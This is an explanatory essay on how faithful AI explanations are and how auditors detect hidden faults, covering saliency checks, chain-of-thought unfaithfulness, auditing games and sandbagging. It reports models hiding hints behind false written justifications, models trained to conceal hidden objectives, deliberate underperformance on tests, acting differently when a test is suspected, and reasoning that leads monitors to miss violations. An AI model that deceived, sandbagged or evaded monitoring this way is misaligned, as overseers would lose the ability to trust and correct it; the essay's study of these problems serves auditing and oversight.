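If an explanation reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so their maps ought to look very different from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

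Maps based on the plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, a method that works from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any trained model.

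Randomising the network changed some methods' maps in ways a person would probably miss. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference in pixel values. The signs in the resulting map show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, these signs were unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture because the multiplication had copied the picture into the map. A doctor looking at such a map of a scan would see anatomy and could easily conclude that the model had used it.

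Some of the methods that failed did better in later evaluations. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so that the researchers knew what a good map should highlight. Plain and guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) likewise argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, including the choice of task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is closer to the original result, since every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights.

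The critics agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute what a particular failure proves. Passing a test doesn't prove much either, since a map could respond to every weight in a network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Taking inputs away

A more demanding test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. If the explanation is faithful, the drop should be large. Researchers also do the reverse, keeping only the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much of the output remains.

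Like Shapley values, this test requires replacing a removed input with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a lender's score loses a point for every $1,000 of debt and gains a point for every year at the same address. An applicant owes $20,000 and has lived at her address for one year, while the averages are $18,000 and nine years. Setting each input to zero changes her score by 20 points for debt and 1 for residence. Setting each to the average changes it by 2 points for debt and 8 for residence. An explanation that ranks debt first would pass the test with zeros and fail it with averages. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of replacement also heavily affects which attribution method ranks best.

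*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One measure checks only whether the credits add up to the difference in the model's output. Some methods guarantee this by construction, so they always pass. Both explanations of the two-input model pass, since 0.5 + 0 and 0.25 + 0.25 both equal 0.5, even though they give race different credits.

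In some experiments, researchers can intervene on a model directly and compare the result with the explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model, using SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values. The correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its measured effect was only 0.26 to 0.28. The scores did not significantly predict whether the effect would be positive or negative. A loan applicant who wants to know whether something helped or hurt her would need the direction most, though the study tested a model's internal features, not items on an application.

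An explanation that scores well on such tests may not be useful, either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that every faithfulness measure it tested poorly predicted whether an explanation helped people in practice.

### Same decision, different explanation

Two almost identical cases with the same outcome should normally get similar explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs whose explanations differed. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and shifted each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, without changing the predicted label.

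Even after random shifts, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, for all three attribution methods tested. This measure is strict, because neighbouring pixels can swap ranks while the map looks much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random shifts left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Deliberate shifts had a much larger effect. In one case, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the maps now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

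They also tested explanations that name the training examples with the most influence on a decision. When they deliberately altered a test picture given to a network that tells roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five. A lender that justified a refusal by pointing to similar past borrowers might have the same problem.

An explanation can be unstable without being wrong. For example, a model's risk score might be the larger of two numbers, 0.501 for debt and 0.500 for missed payments. The gradient attributes the score entirely to debt. If the number for missed payments rises to 0.502, the score barely changes, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to missed payments. Both explanations correctly describe how a tiny further change would affect the score. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their results,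 and say the fragility comes from the network rather than the explanation method. Another method may hide the jump. Shapley values that fill in missing inputs with zero would give each factor about 0.25 in both cases, which is probably closer to what the applicant wants to know.

The mathematics suggests where the trouble should be worst. For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately

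H · δ,

where H is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each input changes. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere. In a network with many inputs, small contributions to this change can add up, much as they do when an attacker changes the output. The explanations were more stable on a dataset of smaller pictures, as this would predict. A lender with a few dozen inputs probably has less to worry about than a hospital that classifies scans.

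Making a model's decisions robust may not stabilise its explanations, because the input changes that most disturb an explanation can be quite different from those that most disturb the decision. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested two defences, rounding the inputs to coarse steps and limiting how sharply the network's output can curve as its inputs change. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues later had some success with the second approach, smoothing networks so that similar inputs get similar explanations. Wang and colleagues measure how much each input's credit varies across slightly altered copies of a picture, then train the network to depend less on the inputs whose credit varies most.

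None of these defences makes an explanation faithful. *Investigating sanity checks* found that a standard measure of stability hardly changed as a model's weights were replaced with random numbers. A regulator that asked only for stable explanations could therefore receive explanations that have little to do with the model.

### Making a biased model look fair

Unlike the tests above, the following studies examined explanations designed to deceive the reader. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a provider can present an unfair model through a simple set of rules that looks fair. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues made SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution tool, give innocent-looking explanations for biased models. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2025) made an insurance model look neutral towards a customer characteristic in its charts, while its predictions for real policyholders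 stayed largely the same, as Huang and Hooker describe in an article for the Wharton School.

An auditor who has the model can recompute the explanation with a standard tool. This would catch a lender that had invented its figures, but not a model that someone had adapted to make the tool produce a misleading explanation, because the tool would produce the same explanation again.

Huang and Hooker advise companies to compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands, rather than rely only on the charts. They also recommend using several explanation methods and checking the results against individual cases. Comparing real outputs would expose the 100-point gap in the two-input example, but it requires records of who belongs to which group, and the provider may not have them.

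Bordt and colleagues think an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. If a lender blames a refusal on debt, the examiner can lower the debt and see whether the score rises. This test can expose a false explanation, but it can't show whether the lender left out another reason. Changing the postcode, for example, might raise the score just as much.

These experiments show that the tools can fail, but not how often providers such as insurers or lenders use them to mislead auditors, because the researchers built or adapted the biased models themselves. Counting the providers that get caught would miss the most successful deceptions. A misleading chart also does not prove bad faith. Huang and Hooker warn that these tools can mislead when nobody intends it, partly because they may test a model on combinations of inputs that hardly any real customer has. To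 get a usable estimate, researchers would have to pick providers at random and compare their explanations with their real decisions, which would require the providers' consent or a regulator's powers.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. A lender that used such a model to assess applications could save this text and offer it as the reasons for each decision. Its advantage over a saliency map is that the model produces its answer partly from this text. But things the text doesn't mention can also influence the answer.

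In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, the models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

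Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the result better than its size did. Models acknowledged some kinds of hint less often than others, and acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

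A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An applicant who received only the answer would usually not learn about the influence, but an auditor who could read the reasoning often would, so access to these models' reasoning is worth requesting.

Some arithmetic shows how much an auditor could conclude if the reasoning does not mention a factor. Suppose a model relies on postcode in 30 per cent of refusals and never mentions postcode unless it relied on it. If it mentions postcode in 40 per cent of the cases where it mattered, the chance that postcode mattered in a refusal that doesn't mention it is

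(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20.

The silence has lowered her suspicion only from 30 to 20 per cent. If the mention rate were 90 per cent, her suspicion would fall to about 4 per cent. The same text could be almost worthless as evidence from one model and quite good evidence from another, and she can't tell which without measuring the rate.

That rate is hard to measure. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appealed to a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the test itself because a hint can shape the steps of an argument without being named in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. This is a good reason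 not to take a 25 per cent mention rate to mean that 75 per cent of the reasoning is false. But an applicant still needs to know if the postcode affected the decision, whether or not the rest of the reasoning is genuine.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used none and looked instead for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still sometimes unfaithful. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. According to Exame, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that six of its models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation, but in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined.

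Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at detecting violations. The UK's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of violations when it saw only a record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison covered or explain why the monitor missed more violations with the reasoning. Exame mentions other tests in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. Plausible justifications may have led the monitor to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged. An auditor could guard against this by recording her judgement of the actions before reading the model's reasons for them.

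### Penalising what the model admits

If a developer trains a model not to write that it plans to cheat, the model might keep cheating without writing about it. According to Google's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour.

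Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and admits 60 of them. If training cuts the admissions to 20 but doesn't change the number of shortcuts, anyone who counts admissions will report that cheating has fallen by two-thirds. Anthropic's experiment suggests that models can also leave shortcuts out of their explanations even when training doesn't penalize the text. The models were rewarded for their answers, and they still rarely mentioned the hints they had learned to follow.

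An outsider who reads only the finished model's reasoning cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or just less open. The training records could show whether the developer had penalised the reasoning, which is a practical argument for outside-the-box access. A regulator that punished providers for every admission in their models' reasoning would also give them a reason to train the admissions away.

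Mowshowitz adds that Argon, the model the safety report covers, can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, but performs worse on hard tasks while doing so. If this holds for other models, written reasoning is most trustworthy on problems the model cannot solve without writing down its steps.

### What a developer can do with a doubtful explanation

Defenders of explanations can accept most of these results and still use explanation tools. Even Bordt and colleagues see a use for explanations in cooperative settings, such as when a company develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Ghorbani and colleagues also deny that their findings make explanations meaningless.

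Wang and colleagues give an example of this cooperative use. They apply LIME, which hides parts of a picture, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show which parts seem to matter. The researchers look for parts that have large weights but are irrelevant or unstable, train the network to rely on them less, and repeat the process. They report that the resulting networks were considerably harder to fool and no less accurate on unaltered pictures.

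Their method has a weakness that one would expect from the earlier tests. They decide what is irrelevant by comparing the network with a second one that they trust to use the right features, so they would miss any irrelevant feature that both networks use. But they don't have to rely on the explanation to tell whether retraining improved the network, because they can attack the retrained network and count its errors.

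A developer can treat any explanation as a lead to follow up. If a map suggests that a cancer detector relies on a ruler in the photograph, she can crop out the ruler and run the model again. If the lead is false, she loses an afternoon. A borrower who is refused a loan cannot run the lender's model to test the explanation, and if it is false, she may lose the chance to contest the decision.

The developer's follow-up tests can still help that borrower later. Once an engineer has confirmed that a model depends on postcode, the company has a record of what it knew and when. A court or regulator with outside-the-box access can then ask why the company kept using the model.

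## Auditing exercises with planted faults

An engineer with the whole model can test whether a cancer detector relies on a ruler in an image, but an outside auditor has only the access the provider gives her. Experts disagree about how much she needs. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur call it the necessary minimum and think auditors can often manage with only limited additions. Researchers can test these views by planting a known fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

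### What the dispute is about

An auditor with black-box access can find a failure, but no finite number of queries can prove there are none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the replies. With access to the model's internal activity, she could also check whether that activity differs between the two users. If her classifiers cannot use it to tell the users apart, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than harmless replies, though a better classifier might still find a difference. White-box access also lets her train the model further, which can bring out dangerous abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

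Cen and Alur are more concerned that the evidence should be about the right system. The same training data or code can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who studies only the data or code learns what the model might do. A trained model's answers are evidence about that model. The same black-box test also works on any model design, so a regulator need not rewrite it whenever a lender replaces its model. Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of such tests guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, because a dishonest provider can give auditors answers that customers would never get. They mention this problem but leave it for future work.

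The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or explain a mistake in an individual case. They would base how much more access to grant on what the auditor has to prove. New York City, for example, requires yearly bias audits that compare how often an automated hiring tool selects people from different groups. Cen and Alur doubt that these audits require more than the tool's outputs and a representative set of applicants.

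They also point out that who bears the burden of proof affects how much a company will disclose. An employer benefits from giving an auditor as little data as possible if she has to prove that its hiring tool is biased, but has a reason to give her more if it has to prove that the tool is fair.

Companies often object that deeper access would expose their models to theft. Casper and colleagues reply that a provider could run an auditor's analyses on its own servers without releasing the weights, or let the auditor work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. If they are right, the main question is whether auditors with deeper access find faults that they would miss with queries alone.

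### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The researchers then trained the model to hide these beliefs.

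*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an auditing game in which three of the four teams discovered the objective that a model had been trained to conceal. The result shows that skilled people can find such a fault. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill and luck. The organisers also cannot rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

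*Diff Mining* later found traces of the false beliefs by comparing the model's scores for possible next words before and after its extra training. Words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, stood out. On Spanish text, colour words did too, which matched a planted belief that reward models rate Spanish answers higher when they contain colour words. An auditor can make this comparison only if the provider keeps the earlier version and lets her use it.

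Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes this work and the company's pre-release audit of its Claude Opus 4 model, which looked for problems such as flattery and hidden goals. Unlike in the games, nobody had a list of the model's faults to check the audit's findings against.

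### How a sparse autoencoder helps an auditor

One of the tools auditors use in these games is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis used to look for superposition in image networks. In a language model, the internal activity at each word is a list of thousands of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites that list as

activity ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

The sparse autoencoder has many directions available, but training penalises both the error in the rebuilt list of activations and the sum of the directions' strengths, so almost all the strengths are zero at any one word. Researchers or another language model then label a direction, for example "AI regulation", based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The auditor reads the labels of the directions that are active while the model answers her.

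The labels are guesses, and the auditor cannot see whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The labels also describe what is active in the model but don't show what caused its answer. A label for AI regulation might appear because the model has a hidden opinion about it or because someone asked about it.

### Finding flaws with queries alone

The exercise closest to the case of a lender used hospital data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict which patients would die or become dependent on care. They made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for one group of patients, so a patient in that group whose risk should have been 50 per cent got a prediction of about 27 per cent. Some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others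 had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and ask the models for predictions but could not see how they worked. It examined each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two unflawed neural networks and asked it to write a simpler formula that imitated each one. With the weights, its formulas accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7 per cent when it could only query the networks.

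These results favour Cen and Alur, at least for a model that has 25 inputs and gives honest answers. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote, which also used only queries, found all 24 flaws. But both auditors had some help. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw the program should look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions did not mention planted flaws, but they listed three categories of problem to report, which matched the three kinds of flaw.

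False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra made 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, or about 11 in each run, and 60 per cent of them failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A regulator could use such a list to decide what to test next, but sending it to a hospital as a list of violations would be unfair.

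### Fifty-six language models

A program can search a stroke model's inputs fairly thoroughly because the set of inputs is fixed, but a language model accepts any text, and a fault may appear only when someone raises a particular subject. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare ways of finding such faults. They chose 14 behaviours, including inventing citations, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

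The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration, for 896 runs per configuration.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
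|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, used by the agent itself | about 35% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, and in user sampling, the model writes what the user might say next. The automated versions use a second language model to write many different prompts and collect the results. All three tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window does not allow them. A regulator who wanted to use the most successful tool would have to ask for more control over the input than customers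 normally have.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped the agent with only some models. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest quarter of the models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

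An auditor with the weights can also use every black-box tool, so she is worse off than one with only black-box access only if the extra information distracts her. AuditBench does not show that black-box access is better, because it compared single tools added to chat. It did not compare an auditor who had only queries with one who could combine every available method. Its tools also did not include further training, which Casper and colleagues consider one of the main benefits of deeper access.

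### Evidence the auditor did not use

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because the agent never used the ordinary text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The automated version did much better, largely because it generated varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

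Other tools misled the agent. Models under pressure to be honest often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those confessions. In another configuration, the agent could read summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program, Petri, had held with the model. This raised its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that deferred to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare. The agent relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of its own.

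The sparse autoencoder had mixed results for a different reason. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose labels about regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found relevant features related to programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

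A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. They had to filter the autoencoder's output in several stages before the agent could use it. A law that gives a regulator access to a model's weights may therefore achieve little if the regulator can't pay for people and software to interpret them.

The scoring behind the success rates is also lenient, since a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. An official who made ten accusations to prove one would soon lose credibility. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the exercise could not measure how often the agent would accuse a provider whose model had none.

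### Models that perform below their ability

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that penalised false accusations. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they might release a sandbagging model with too few.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models. Two sandbagged, scoring well below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were honest but had odd, harmless habits. A second team of three or four people had to tell them apart. Their first attempt took up to 160 hours of work, and they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, compared with the three they would have got right by calling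 every model honest. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones of sandbagging.

The team had relied too much on reading the models' answers, where harmless habits often looked suspicious. They also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests, which was better evidence than any the team got from the answers. But probes also flagged honest models, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

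In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. For this reason, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

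Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do can ask the developer to train it briefly on correct examples from the test and then measure it again, and may not need to decide whether it was underperforming. The examples have to come from the same test, since training on other tasks did not work. This is good evidence for Casper and colleagues' position, because the most effective method in the game required permission to change the model.

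The method may work less well on other tasks and models. The tests had clear correct answers, which an open-ended task may not have, and models that the researchers trained to underperform may be easier to restore than ones that came to underperform on their own. The exercise also had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five in an easier trial game, so it cannot provide reliable error rates.

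### Bias that nobody planted

Two studies from 2026 examined behaviour that no one had planted, and their findings about white-box tools seem at first to conflict. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested language models on simulated decisions, including rating 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. The usual black-box test for bias changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the ratings. Cyberey and colleagues instead left gender out of the application and used steering vectors to change the model's internal representation of it.

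They first found a direction v in the model's internal activity that separates text about women from text about men. For each application, they removed whatever signal of gender the activity already contained, leaving h₀, and then added the direction back in different amounts:

h′ = h₀ + λv,

where λ runs from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end. The bias score is how fast the probability of a "bad" rating changes as λ rises. A negative score means the model treats men as worse risks.

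They later ran another black-box test, replacing the applicant's gender with a first name. The table gives the scores in percentage points, based on only the most clearly male or female names.

| Model | Stated gender changed | Name changed | Internal activity changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
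| Fin-Llama3, a finance model | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama 3.1 and would have got the direction of the bias wrong for the finance model. The white-box test gave reason to look further. But the test with names detected much of the same bias without access to the weights, so the stated-gender test failed because it was a poor test.

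The sizes in the last column are not strictly comparable with the others, because the first two columns show a difference between groups of applications and the last shows a slope on a scale that the researchers had to construct. A court would probably find the result with names easier to understand, since no applicant has her gender changed inside the model. But the white-box method is more precise. Adding names slightly changed how much the models relied on other facts, such as credit history, while the internal change barely affected this.

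Black-box results can depend heavily on how the auditor asks. In a simulated criminal trial, a model trained on legal texts convicted speakers of African American English about 3 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English. When the researchers stated the defendant's race instead, it convicted black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones. Both white-box scores showed the model favoring the same group, but they were 19.7 and 4.6 points, depending on which texts the researchers had used to find the direction for race. Neither kind of audit can produce a figure for this model that a regulator should compare with a legal limit.

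### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and used experiments to find its cause. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values that were not a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

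The researchers then asked whether interpretability tools could help predict the results of such experiments. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The agent had either no tool or one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity: a sparse autoencoder and two that describe the activity in plain language. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same when the researchers used agents from other companies and when they had another AI model spend a night improving the instructions.

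Earlier auditing games had found all three kinds of tool useful, and Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A planted fault often adds something to the model's activity that is unrelated to the conversation. If chocolate keeps appearing when nobody has mentioned food, the auditor has a clue. Natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, such as the word "max", so the tool reports a concept the auditor can already see. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour. But for one tool, the descriptions included a statement that the cause produced the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases in which the change made a difference.

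Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas for auditors to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and some of the causes are easier to guess once someone has found them.

The two studies are compatible because they used internal access differently. Cyberey and colleagues chose a concept in advance, changed it inside the model and measured the result. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read the model's activity but not change anything, because an agent that could change the prompt would have run the experiment and seen the answer. An auditor who can only read internal activity is therefore in a much weaker position than one who can change it, though both might be described as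 having white-box access.

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments needed only prompts and responses, and a full investigation cost one or two dollars. Where a regulator can run such an experiment, she should prefer it to reading the model's activity. Questions with no clear experiment are harder, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. Even complete access to the model may not answer them. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and the company could not find the exact cause.

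### What a fair comparison would need

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Training on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and that a model which reasoned its way to the same behaviour might reveal it in writing. Auditors therefore can't estimate their success rate on real faults by simply lowering the rate from these games.

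A good test of how access affects auditing would give the same auditors the same amount of time and change only what they may see. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) comes close to this for one kind of task, in which an AI auditor tries to guess a secret that a model has been trained to keep. The researchers tried to vary only the information that each tool supplied. With human teams, the organisers would also have to assign access at random, or the most skilled people might end up with the most access.

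The auditors would need training in every method they were allowed to use, or the test would measure their inexperience. They would also have to examine models without faults, to show how often they raise false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 100 models, of which five have a hidden fault, with a method that finds 58 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models. On average, the regulator would find about three of the five faulty models and wrongly accuse the providers of nine or ten sound ones. The 58 per cent comes from AuditBench's best tool, but the 10 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured that tool's rate of false alarms.

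None of these exercises included a provider that falsified its answers. The auditors always queried the real model, which is the best case for black-box testing and the condition a regulator can least take for granted. A game could simulate a dishonest provider by letting one team control the model's replies as well as the model. The organisers could then compare auditors who saw only those replies with auditors who could run the model on a machine they controlled.

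## Experiments on people who are given explanations

Most people affected by an automated decision cannot run experiments on the model. A loan officer deciding whether to follow its advice, or a refused applicant deciding whether to complain, has only the output and whatever explanation comes with it. Even a faithful explanation helps accountability only if someone can use it to notice and challenge an error. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by giving volunteers, doctors and lawyers the outputs of AI systems, often including wrong ones, and varying the explanations.

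Many of these experiments measure overreliance on wrong outputs, and some measure automation bias, the broader tendency to go along with a machine whether it is right or wrong.

### A clear formula and unusual apartments

Rudin expects readable models to help people notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its answers. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Every version gave the same rounded price for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

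Before seeing each of the model's prices, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed best, so they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who could not.

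The formula may have distracted participants from the apartment. In a later experiment, participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the model's prediction, and those shown the clear formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people shown it in the earlier experiments. In the final experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear formula almost disappeared. A lender could adopt both remedies at little expense by asking staff to record a view before they see the score and by flagging applications unlike those the model was trained on.

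The participants in the first experiment were online workers who earned $2.50 however well they did. The results are a good reason to doubt that a formula helps someone making many quick decisions. They are weaker evidence about whether one helps a defence lawyer, who may spend hours looking for a mistake in one client's score.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's reasoning as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Regulators have hoped that this would help clinicians catch the model's errors. In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether it does.

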